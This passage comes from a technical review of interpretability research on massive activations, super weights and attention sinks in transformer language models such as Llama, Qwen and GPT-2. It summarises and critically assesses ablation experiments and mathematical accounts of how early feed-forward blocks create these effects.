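The team trained three small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text (as Xiao and colleagues had done), and one with the learned keys and values. All three reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, which would mean a perplexity of about 21. Massive activations formed in the first two models but not in the third, where the largest values grew gradually with depth. Most of the third model's attention went to the extra entry, even in the first layer. Its heads therefore still had a sink, but the sink was a parameter instead of a token.

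Three other ways of adding a bias failed to prevent massive activations. The first fixed k′ and v′ at zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. The second extended every query and key by one learned entry. The third added a learned constant v′ to each head's output without changing the attention weights.

Adding the constant v′ alone failed, though it should have been enough if heads only needed a constant in their output. Gu and colleagues found that an added constant doesn't remove sinks either. Heads therefore seem mainly to need somewhere to put unwanted attention, with a score they can learn to control, and the constant in the output may be a by-product.

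### One weight in seven billion

A value that appears in a single layer must come from that layer's weights. In Llama models, those weights are in an early feed-forward block, and two teams have identified and removed them.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, fed the start marker to Llama 3 8B and identified the five largest entries of the long vector that W_down maps back to the channels in the feed-forward block of layer 2. They call the rows of W_gate and W_up that produce these entries massive weights. There are 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 such weights, or 0.0005 per cent of the model. Setting them to zero raised the average perplexity on three collections of text from 8.22 to 122.74 and cut accuracy from 73.0 to 39.4 per cent. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 3.61 to 1,134.77.

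They also did the reverse, keeping the five rows and setting all the others in the two matrices to zero. This removes thousands of times as many weights, but Llama 3 8B still had a perplexity of 20.95 and an accuracy of 71.0 per cent. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping even one row of each matrix was almost enough to preserve accuracy. Oh and colleagues infer that training concentrates on the massive weights. The data fit a more modest conclusion equally well, that the model needs this particular block to write the constant but can do without most of what the block does with the text. The 70B model relies more on the other rows, since its accuracy fell from 80.1 to 59.4 per cent when only the five remained.

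Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, narrowed the cause down further, to a single number. They searched for a layer where both the input and the output of W_down contain an extreme value. If the input entry x_k and the weight w_jk are both unusually large, their product accounts for nearly all of output channel j. In the original Llama 7B they found one such super weight, in the third layer. These were the effects of removing it:

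| Llama 7B | WikiText perplexity | Mean accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211.11 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.22% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 720.57 | 50.09% |

Removing the super weight did far more damage than removing 7,000 other outliers, although it is not the largest weight in the model. Its removal also reduced the massive activation by 75 per cent. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

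The same search found a weight in the second layer of Llama 2 7B that writes to channel 2533, and one in the fourth layer of Llama 2 13B that writes to channel 4743. Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw massive activations in these same layers, and both channels are on their list. Yu and colleagues started from the block that writes the values and Sun, Chen and colleagues from the hidden states, so their agreement is good evidence that each weight is a main cause of the spike in its model.

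In the last row of the table, the researchers removed the weight but put the massive activation back. The model recovered only a little over 40 per cent of the lost accuracy, and its perplexity was still 721. Yu and colleagues conclude that the massive activation explains only part of the weight's importance. The weight affects its channel at every token, so removing it may also do harm elsewhere. The exact share is uncertain, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to the second decimal. That would be strange in a model with such high perplexity, and it may be a copying error.

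Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral 7B, using coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose from below 14 to at least 3,500 in all four models. To check whether the location depends on the text, they also ran 1,000 samples through OLMo 1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every sample.

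They zeroed the largest weights of W_down in five other models and saw no effect, which they take as a sign that not all language models have super weights. But in these five models they chose weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of large weights can do little harm. The null result is therefore evidence against using size alone to find super weights, and leaves open whether the five models have any.

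### Where suppression does little harm

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested whether the Llama 2 results hold in other models. They examined 18 models and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo 2 7B. They repeated the two interventions, again at the layer where the values first appear. The perplexities below are for WikiText text preceded by a start marker.

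| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |

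Setting the values to their average was harmless in every model, so the claim that they are constant holds up well. The claim that models depend on them generalises less well. When the values were set to zero in the 17 models with massive activations, perplexity on WikiText rose by less than 12 per cent in eight and ten- to twenty-five-fold in three, and the other six collapsed. Llama 3.2 3B was among those six, so it clearly depends on a few extreme values. Yet it is also one of the five models in which Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect from removing the largest weights, which supports the suspicion that their search missed the weights behind those values.

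Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Most of the models without gated feed-forward blocks were unaffected, but Falcon 7B also lacks them and was badly damaged. The damage tended to be greatest where massive activations rise quickly in the first few layers and then stay flat, as in Llama 2 7B, though this tendency was weak. In Falcon 2 11B, massive activations rise in several steps, and zeroing them raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

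The intervention may explain part of this tendency, because Owen and colleagues changed the values at only one layer. If a single block writes the constant, erasing it there removes it for good, but if several blocks contribute, the later ones may rebuild it. If a model of the second kind suffers little damage, that is weak evidence that it can do without massive activations. Something similar may be true of Gemma 2. Oh and colleagues removed all of W_gate and W_up in the layer they targeted without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but zeroing the massive activations hurt Gemma 2 2B. In that model the values keep growing across the layers, so perhaps no single feed-forward block produces them.

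The learned keys and values of Sun, Chen and colleagues were also less general than they had seemed. A newly trained GPT-2 that used them again had much smaller massive activations, but it did worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found no difference between their models, but had compared them only on validation data.

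The method failed in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters. The largest value was 1,416 without the learned keys and values and 1,512 with them, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 50.3 to 49.6 per cent. Attention went to the extra entry in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start marker. The median magnitude rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest value was only about 490 times the median and strictly no longer met the criterion. Owen and colleagues still count this as a failure, which seems right because the largest value had not shrunk.

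Other changes to training worked better. Rescaling the weights during training cut the largest activation to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5 per cent. Combining this with the learned keys and values gave 158 and 52.0 per cent. Replacing every normalisation with a function that squashes large inputs gave 47 and 49.9 per cent. Attention still concentrated on a few positions in all these models, an early sign that training can reduce massive activations without removing attention sinks.

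### A constant and the uniform account

These results don't count against the additive version of the uniform account, which is compatible with any pattern of activations. The mechanistic version, on which every component works in small and similar steps, fails for Llama 2 7B, because one layer raises a channel of the first token from an ordinary value to a magnitude of over 2,000, and later blocks depend on the result. Even the weaker claim that most components make small and similar contributions most of the time has to allow for a rare exception that the model cannot do without.

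One could defend gradual integration as a claim only about information, since a constant carries none. The results from setting the values to their average support this defence. Progress towards a prediction could still be gradual in everything that depends on the text. But the account would then not cover every component. It would leave out a feed-forward block whose main function, at least in the smaller Llama models, is to write nearly the same vector for every text.

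The defence also shows why the damage from removing something is a poor measure of how much information it holds. Four numbers out of 40,000 can be essential to Llama 2 7B and still carry almost no information about the sentence. Size is also a poor guide to importance, since GPT-2 has massive activations but performs almost as well when they are set to zero. In OPT and Phi-2, which also perform almost as well after this edit, the values build up over many layers, so those models are much weaker evidence against small steps than Llama 2 is.

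## How one early feed-forward block creates a massive activation and turns a token into a sink

In Llama 2 7B, the massive activation on the first token comes from the feed-forward block of the second layer. Removing weights from such blocks shows how much a model depends on their output, but not how a block with the same formula as its neighbours can produce a value of 2,500, or why it does so for the first token and hardly any other. Sun and colleagues address both questions in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, mainly using Llama 2 7B. Two other teams have since given partly different answers for other models.

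### The life of a massive activation

Sun and colleagues recorded the three largest channel magnitudes after every block. They also recorded each block's output before the model added it to the stream, to see whether a spike came from a few blocks or built up over many. One or two early blocks, which they call step-up blocks, produced nearly the whole spike. Near the end of the network, one to four step-down blocks cancelled it by adding values of the same size with the opposite sign.

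| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2. All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward, but attention blocks do some of the cancelling, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block does all of it.

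In Llama 2 7B, 57 blocks lie between the step-up and the step-down block. Blocks in this stretch typically add a hundred to a thousand times less to the spike channels than the step-up block did. They also have little effect on the direction of the hidden state. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, show that a small change δ to a hidden state h alters the normalised vector by about

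√d · δ⊥ / ‖h‖

where δ⊥ is the part of δ at right angles to h. They use this to argue that a long vector keeps its direction better during training, but the formula applies equally to what later blocks add. An update of length 10, at right angles to a hidden state of length 3,000, turns it by about 0.2 degrees. The same update turns a hidden state of length 13, which is more typical of an ordinary token, by nearly 40 degrees.

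In the middle of the network, each block therefore reads almost the same input for the first token and barely changes it. The idea that every block refines a running estimate doesn't fit this token, though it may fit the tokens around it. The token's ordinary channels are still in the stream, but blocks can hardly read them until the spike is gone. Models may cancel the spike because standard training also scores the prediction made at the first token, and with the spike in place the final normalisation would leave almost nothing else to predict from.

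### What sets the first token apart

Sun and colleagues tested whether the token's identity matters by placing each vocabulary item at the start of a text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the items produced a spike there (31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B), although they rarely do so at later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

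The explanation in "The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink" starts from the causal mask. Let x(s) be the normalised hidden state of token s, and let M_n be the matrix that combines head n's value matrix with its share of the final matrix. The attention block's output for token t is

F(t) = Σ_n Σ_s a_n(t,s) · M_n x(s)

where n runs over the heads and s over the visible tokens. For the first token every weight is one, so the output is

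F(1) = (Σ_n M_n) x(1) = M x(1)

The matrix M is the same for every text, so attention acts on this one token as a fixed linear map. Sun and colleagues argue that this map steers the token towards the direction that triggers the spike.

This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose M gives nearly every vocabulary item the same component along some direction. In the first layer of a Llama model, x(s) depends only on which token s is, so each head averages over vectors that share this component, and later tokens get it too. Averaging reduces only the part in which the vectors differ. Whatever distinguishes the first token must therefore lie in that part, where a later non-linear step could detect it by its size.

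Peng and colleagues give a simple model of the size difference. They treat each value vector as a shared direction u plus an individual direction s_i at right angles to it:

v_i = α·u + √(1 − α²) · s_i

If a token puts weights p_i on these vectors, the expected squared length of its output is

α² + (1 − α²) · Σ_i p_i²

For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is 1. If α² is 0.5 and a later token spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, the sum is 0.25 and the length is about 0.79. Peng and colleagues measured the actual lengths in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a start marker, and found averages of 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second, 0.66 for the ninth and 0.59 far into the text.

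They also hold that the first token's output has a more consistent direction across texts. Their model implies the opposite, because mixing removes the individual parts and leaves the shared one. In the example above, the cosine between the output and u is 0.71 for the first token and 0.89 for the later one. Length is therefore the better candidate for the mark, but the difference is small. The first token's output is on average only 6 per cent longer than the second's in Llama 3.1 8B, and 1 per cent longer in Llama 3.2 1B. Peng and colleagues' plots show first tokens forming a separate cluster before the second layer's feed-forward block, but it remains unclear exactly how such a small difference becomes decisive.

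Experiments by Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, give better evidence that isolation from other tokens is the cause. When they stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones, it became a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but scaling up its hidden state did not. RMSNorm probably accounts for the difference, because it removes any scaling of the whole hidden state before the next block. It doesn't remove the effect of a larger attention output, which changes the hidden state's direction by increasing that output's share relative to the embedding.

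Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, inserted a fixed token at a chosen position in their training texts. The inserted token replaced the first token as the sink when it was near the start, but the first token remained the sink when the insertion was beyond about the sixteenth position. This fits an account based on mixing, because a token near the start has few earlier tokens to mix with.

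Mistral 7B is an exception, because its sink evidently depends on the start marker itself. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the share of sink heads fell from 87 to 2 per cent in Mistral, but only from 94 to 89 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute this dependence to training with a sliding attention window, because the first token soon falls outside the window. The vocabulary test covered only Llama and Qwen models, so its result may not hold for Mistral.

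Full stops and line breaks spike too, although other tokens precede them. Sun and colleagues trace this to the learned weights that follow RMSNorm. These weights make a vector longer than usual if its large entries coincide with large weights. Delimiter embeddings match the weights closely, and in many early-layer heads a delimiter then attends mostly to itself. This leaves it nearly as isolated as a first token, and it spikes through the same process. But every full stop has the same embedding, so this doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break spikes in Llama 2 7B.

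### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The next step depends on the product inside a gated feed-forward block. Let x be the normalised input, which has length √d, and let g_i and u_i be the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up. Let D_ki be the entry of W_down that carries intermediate entry i to channel k. The exact output is

F(x)_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i·x) · (u_i·x)

Sun and colleagues found that for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the vector W_gate x almost unchanged. If we replace SiLU(z) with z, the output becomes a quadratic form:

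F(x)_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (g_i·x)(u_i·x) = xᵀ S_k x

with S_k = ½ Σ_i D_ki (g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ)

S_k is symmetric, so it has eigenvalues λ_m with perpendicular unit eigenvectors s_m, and

xᵀ S_k x = Σ_m λ_m (s_m·x)²

In the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, a single eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Call it λ and its eigenvector s. Since s has length 1 and x has length √d, s·x equals √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Therefore

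F(x)_k ≈ λ (s·x)² = λ · d · cos²θ

(The version printed in the paper has √d and an unsquared cosine, which doesn't follow from the preceding line and is probably a misprint.)

With d = 4,096, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets an output of 1,024λ, and one with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 10λ, so a tenfold difference in cosine produces a hundredfold difference in output. A randomly oriented token gets λ on average, because its squared cosine averages 1/4,096. If λ were 2.5, the token with a cosine of 0.5 would get 2,560, about the size of the largest value in Llama 2 7B, while a randomly oriented token would average 2.5.

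Sun and colleagues computed the matrices for every channel and feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B and found unusually large ones only in the spike channels of the step-up and step-down blocks. In these channels, W_down has a few abnormally large entries, and the corresponding rows g_i and u_i are nearly parallel. If g_i is a positive multiple of u_i, the product (g_i·x)(u_i·x) is a positive multiple of (u_i·x)², so it is never negative and is large whenever x points along u_i in either direction. Llama 3 8B also has unusually large matrices in its spike channels, 788, 1384 and 4062.

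The spike channels also share nearly the same eigenvector s, which explains why they spike together. The ratio between two channels' activations is the ratio of their eigenvalues for every token. In Llama 2 7B, the two spikes have opposite signs and differ in size by a factor of about 1.7, so their eigenvalues should too.

This evidence comes from inspecting weights and activations without changing them. Yu and colleagues provided some of the missing causal evidence by removing the super weight, a single entry of W_down.

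The step-up block is an ordinary feed-forward block with a few unusual weights. Its output varies smoothly with its input, and the activation jumps from one layer to the next because the block responds steeply to one direction. Only a few of the block's thousands of intermediate entries seem to produce the spike, so the exception to small steps may be confined to part of the block. Sun and colleagues also found spikes in models they trained with other kinds of block, so the gated design is not essential.

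### From spike to sink key

The next attention block reads a normalised copy of the spike token. Take two invented tokens with four channels each, (1000, 1, 1, 1) and (1000, −3, 2, 5). RMSNorm gives both a length of 2:

(1000, 1, 1, 1) → (2.000, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002)

(1000, −3, 2, 5) → (2.000, −0.006, 0.004, 0.010)

The results are almost identical. With 1 in place of 1,000, the first vector would stay at (1, 1, 1, 1) and the second would become (0.32, −0.96, 0.64, 1.60), so the tokens would still differ clearly. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for spike tokens point in different directions before the step-up block, and afterwards the cosine between them approaches 1.

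Once the spike is large enough, increasing it further barely changes its value after RMSNorm, because no entry in a normalized hidden state with d channels can exceed √d. With 4,096 channels, that limit is 64. If the ordinary entries are about 0.2, a spike of 100 becomes 63.5 and a spike of 2,500 becomes 64.0.

To get a key, a head multiplies the normalised vector by its key matrix W_K. When only the spike channels C have sizeable entries, the product reduces to

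k ≈ Σ_{c in C} x_c · w_c

where w_c is the column of W_K that belongs to channel c. In Llama 2 7B the key is then about 55 times one column minus 32 times another, in every text. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions.

If training aligns most of a head's queries more closely with the spike token's fixed key than with the keys of other tokens, the spike token gets the highest score regardless of the text. Heads whose queries lie closer to ordinary keys distribute their attention according to content. The evidence for this contrast is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of one head of each kind. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot illustrates the contrast more than it tests it. Firmer support comes from Gu and colleagues, who found that sink keys are short but point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

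A value matrix also receives a nearly constant vector from a spike token, so it can learn to map that vector close to zero. Fu and colleagues found that the sink token's values vary much less than those of other tokens.

If the spike creates the sink, sink heads should appear in the layer after the step-up block. Peng and colleagues report the share of sink heads averaged over all layers, over all but the first, and so on, from which one can work out the share in each early layer. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start marker, the share was close to zero in layers 1 and 2 and averaged 95 per cent from layer 3 onwards. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B show the same jump. In a model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, the spike appears at the end of layer 2, as expected if it creates the sink.

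With the start marker in place, however, about 37 per cent of heads in layer 1 and 99 per cent in layer 2 were sink heads before any spike existed. The marker's embedding is the same in every text, so these heads had a constant target. A sink apparently requires a recognisable, nearly constant key. A spike is one way, but not the only way, to make such a key from an arbitrary first token.

### A single channel as the trigger

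Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject part of this explanation in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. To test the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged, they compared the vector W_gate x before and after SiLU for first tokens in six models. If SiLU left its input exactly unchanged, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1.

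| Model | Layer of the spike | Gating channel | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (a Llama derivative) | 2 | 717 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 4626 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption approximately holds only in Llama 2 7B, the model Sun and colleagues used for their derivation. But the test compares entire vectors with thousands of entries, while the spike depends on only a few of those entries. SiLU could suppress most of the vector and still pass on those few almost unchanged. The low values for the two Qwen-based models therefore show that the derivation doesn't apply to them as written, but not that their spike channels behave differently.

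Mao and colleagues propose that a single input channel controls the spike. They fed Llama 3.2 1B sequences of five random tokens. One sequence began with the Czech word "stejně". At the input to the step-up block, this token had a value of 8.807 in channel 894, and all its other entries were below 2 in absolute value. The four later tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in that channel, and none of them spiked. The channel is different in the other models, and in some of them a strongly negative value triggers the spike.

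They then gave the block random inputs from a distribution that occasionally produces very large numbers. Moving the largest number into channel 894 produced a massive activation, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. Larger numbers produced larger spikes, up to about 400.

The mathematics is close to that of the quadratic amplifier. Let input channel i have the value c while the rest of the input stays fixed. As c grows, SiLU passes on the intermediate entries for which W_gate(j,i) is positive and suppresses those for which it is negative. The output approaches

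F(x) ≈ c² · Σ_j W_gate(j,i) · W_up(j,i) · D_j

where D_j is column j of W_down and the sum runs over the entries SiLU passes on. For channel 894, one column accounts for 99.98 per cent of the squared size of the coefficients, when each is multiplied by the length of its column. That column itself has the shape of a massive activation, with a few huge entries. Because the output grows with c², this term is about 73 times larger for a value of 8.807 than for 1.029.

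To connect the channel to the sink, the researchers ran ten ordinary sentences through Llama 3.2 1B and overwrote channel 894 of the first token just before the step-up block. They then measured the average attention on that token in the next layer. At the channel's usual value of about 8.8, the average was 0.89, and it stayed there for every value down to −2.5. At −7.5 and below, it was about 0.46. The curve was nearly the same for all ten sentences, with a standard deviation below 0.03. The 0.46 may overstate how much of the sink remains, because the average includes attention from the first tokens of each sentence, which have few other tokens to attend to. Even attention across a ten-token sentence would give 0.29.

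The intervention shows that a strongly negative value in this one channel is enough to weaken the sink, but that the sink doesn't need a high value there. A first token forced into the range of the later tokens in the "stejně" sequence, about −0.8 to 1.0, would still have kept its full score. Something else in the first token's input must therefore maintain the sink. Perhaps its other channels also push towards the trigger, so that only a large negative value in channel 894 can outweigh them. A much smaller spike would then be enough to keep the sink, since spikes of 100 and 2,500 look nearly the same after RMSNorm. Mao and colleagues show that massive activations are present at +25 and absent at −25, which leaves open what happens near zero.

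The absence of a spike at −25 also shows that the purely quadratic formula, λ(s·x)², fails for strongly negative projections. Squaring makes these projections large and positive, so under the formula the spike should return, but SiLU prevents this by suppressing negative inputs.

### The role of the normalisation weights

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the spike to what they call the Massive Emergence Layer, and attribute part of it to the weighted RMSNorm just before that layer's feed-forward block. In Qwen3 4B, their main example, this is layer 7. In the preceding layers, the RMSNorm produces vectors of similar length for all tokens. In layer 7, the first token's vector comes out much longer than the others, mostly because its large entries fall on the channels with the largest learned weights. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

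They removed the two components in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. Removing the RMSNorm also removed the rescaling to a fixed length, so the first result doesn't isolate the effect of the learned weights. The second result fits poorly with the claim that a single layer explains everything, since other layers of Qwen3 4B can evidently produce large values too, even if they don't last.

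In all three accounts, an early feed-forward block writes extreme values to a few fixed channels when its input contains a specific pattern, and the residual stream then carries these values through the middle of the network. The accounts differ mainly in how they describe the pattern. Sun and colleagues describe it as a direction, Mao and colleagues as one channel, and Shi and colleagues as an alignment with the normalisation weights. All three descriptions can be true of the same block. If the trigger direction lies mostly along one channel, and that channel has a large normalisation weight, then a high value in the channel and a high cosine with the direction are nearly the same thing. Sun and colleagues fold the normalisation weights into the matrices that follow, so the effect that Shi and colleagues describe would appear in their analysis as part of the feed-forward block.

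The teams also mostly agree on the layer. Block 14 of Qwen3 8B is the feed-forward block of layer 7, where Shi and colleagues also place the origin. For Qwen2.5 7B, both teams name layer 4, and Sun and colleagues report a second step in layer 5. The Llama 3.1 family is an exception. Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues give layer 2 for the DeepSeek derivative. Shi's and Mao's teams both mean the layer where massive activations first appear, so the difference is unexplained. Layer 2 fits better with Peng and colleagues' measurements, in which sinks begin at layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B when there is no start marker.

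Shi and colleagues also noticed new massive activations in the last two layers but did not explain them. In Qwen3 8B, the step-down blocks are the feed-forward blocks of those two layers. The new activations may be the output that cancels the spike, since a block that removes a spike has to write values just as large.

They also conclude that sinks result from massive activations and not from softmax. The early sinks on Llama's start marker count against this, as do experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which replacing softmax with an unnormalised sigmoid removed both sinks and massive activations.

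### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 reaches a similar result by another route, according to Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. The model's learned position vectors give the first token an explicit mark from the start. Its heads also add a learned constant b, the query bias, to every query. The score for token s therefore contains the term

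b · (W_K x(s))

which is the same whichever token is attending. In most of the deeper layers, this term is much larger for the first token than for any other. The feed-forward block of the first layer turns the first position's vector into massive activations, and these fall on the channels that contribute most to the term.

Ran-Milo and colleagues compared the intact 124-million-parameter model with altered versions on 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code. In the deeper layers, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

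| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped after the first feed-forward block | 0.035 |
| Unprocessed position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
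| Three spike channels removed from the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Three random channels removed from the key matrices | 0.563 |

The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal after the first feed-forward block transforms it, and hardly at all to the original vector. The token's embedding makes almost no difference.

Llama forms sinks even though it has neither learned position vectors nor query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that attention sinks have no universal mechanism and that a remedy for one architecture may fail in another. GPT-2 shares the broad pattern of an early feed-forward block that writes extreme values and key matrices that read them, but its sink depends only partly on those values. With the three spike channels removed from the key matrices, the first token still kept 65 per cent of its usual attention.

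## Attention heads that use the sink to do nothing, and evidence that sinks carry information

One attention head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, attends to the text when an apostrophe triggers it and otherwise gives nearly all its attention to the start marker, which is the first token. Ran-Milo reproduces the head's attention pattern to illustrate a common explanation of sinks, which is that a head has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute, and attention to the first token has almost no effect.

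Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in the seventeenth layer of Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens when the text is computer code from GitHub but concentrates on the first token when it is a Wikipedia article. When they set the head's values to zero, the model's loss rose considerably on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia. They call a head active at tokens where it adds substantially to the residual stream and dormant where it adds little.

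The change in loss is better evidence than the attention pattern, because a head could attend to the first token and still write something that improves the model's predictions. Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also switch with context, but two clear examples can't show what share of sink heads work this way.

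### Why a short value vector silences a head

Let a be the weight that a head gives the first token when it updates token t. Its output is

o(t) = a · v(1) + Σ_{s>1} a(t,s) · v(s)

and since the remaining weights add up to 1 − a, the length of the output is at most

a · ‖v(1)‖ + (1 − a) · max ‖v(s)‖

where the maximum runs over the other tokens. Suppose ordinary values have length 1 and the first token's value has length 0.1. With a = 0.95, the output can be no longer than 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145. With a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55. If the first token's value also had length 1, the limit would be 1 whatever the weight. A head therefore needs both a large weight on the sink and a short value there to write almost nothing.

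Guo and colleagues measured the lengths of value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B after multiplying them by each head's output matrix. On average over all layers and heads, the start marker's vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Gu and colleagues had found the same before this multiplication, but measuring afterward is the better test because the output matrix could lengthen a short value vector before it reaches the residual stream.

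This account is close to that of Sun, Chen and colleagues, who described the sink's contribution as an implicit bias. The two accounts differ on whether this constant bias is large enough to matter. Most heads in the small models of Gu and colleagues readily used an artificial key with a value of zero, so the ability to write nothing was evidently more important for these heads than the ability to add a constant.

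### A small task that produces sinks

Guo and colleagues designed the Bigram-Backcopy task to study how dormant heads form. Its vocabulary has 64 characters, and every sequence begins with a start marker. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and were estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are the triggers "t", "e" and the space. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it, so "ht" is always followed by "h".

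A feed-forward block can learn the table, because each prediction depends only on the current character, but copying requires attention. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this task, and the feed-forward block learned the table while the attention block learned to copy. Zeroing the attention block's output ruined copying but didn't affect the other predictions. Zeroing the feed-forward block's output reduced the other predictions to near chance, but copying remained much better than chance. The head attended to the previous character at triggers and to the start marker at all other characters. The start marker's value vector was the shortest in the sequence.

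The task gave rise to three linked phenomena that Guo and colleagues also observed in large models:

- attention sinks;
- "value-state drains", their name for the short values of sink tokens;
- "residual-state peaks", hidden states of sink tokens that are much longer than those of other tokens. This is nearly the same thing as a massive activation, measured over the whole vector instead of channel by channel.

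The first two appeared in the one-layer model. Peaks appeared only in models with at least three layers and in one with two full layers followed by an extra feed-forward block. When the researchers set the output of that model's first layer to zero, the peak vanished, and the attention scores and values in the next layer returned to normal. They take this to confirm that the peak contributes to the sink. But the edit also removed everything else the first layer had computed, so it doesn't isolate the peak's effect.

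### How training makes a head dormant

In the one-layer model, both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after 1,000 training steps. Yet the score of the start marker continued to rise and its value continued to shrink long afterwards. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the feed-forward block already gives the right probabilities p_v after an ordinary character v. Let α be the start marker's attention score and β its value. The M other characters have a score of zero, M_k of them are character k, and the value of character k adds ξ_k to the prediction for k. The scores for the next character are then

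log p_v + (e^α · β + Σ_k M_k ξ_k e_k) / (e^α + M)

where e_k is a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The first term is already correct, so anything the head adds makes the prediction worse, unless it adds the same amount to every character, which softmax ignores.

Suppose β is zero. For large α, the head's unwanted contribution is then proportional to e^(−α). Near the minimum, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so both the extra loss and its slope are proportional to e^(−2α). Gradient descent therefore gives

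dα/dt ≈ c · e^(−2α), and so α ≈ ½ log t + constant

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to the score. The sink keeps growing because a little unwanted attention always remains on the text, but it grows more and more slowly.

When α is fixed and large, most of the head's output comes from β, so training removes every part of β that favours some characters over others. This leaves the average of β's initial entries, repeated for every character, plus a small correction that cancels the remaining contribution of the text. With 64 characters and a random start, β shrinks to about an eighth of its initial length. A harmless value attracts more attention, and more attention makes training push the value harder towards being harmless. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

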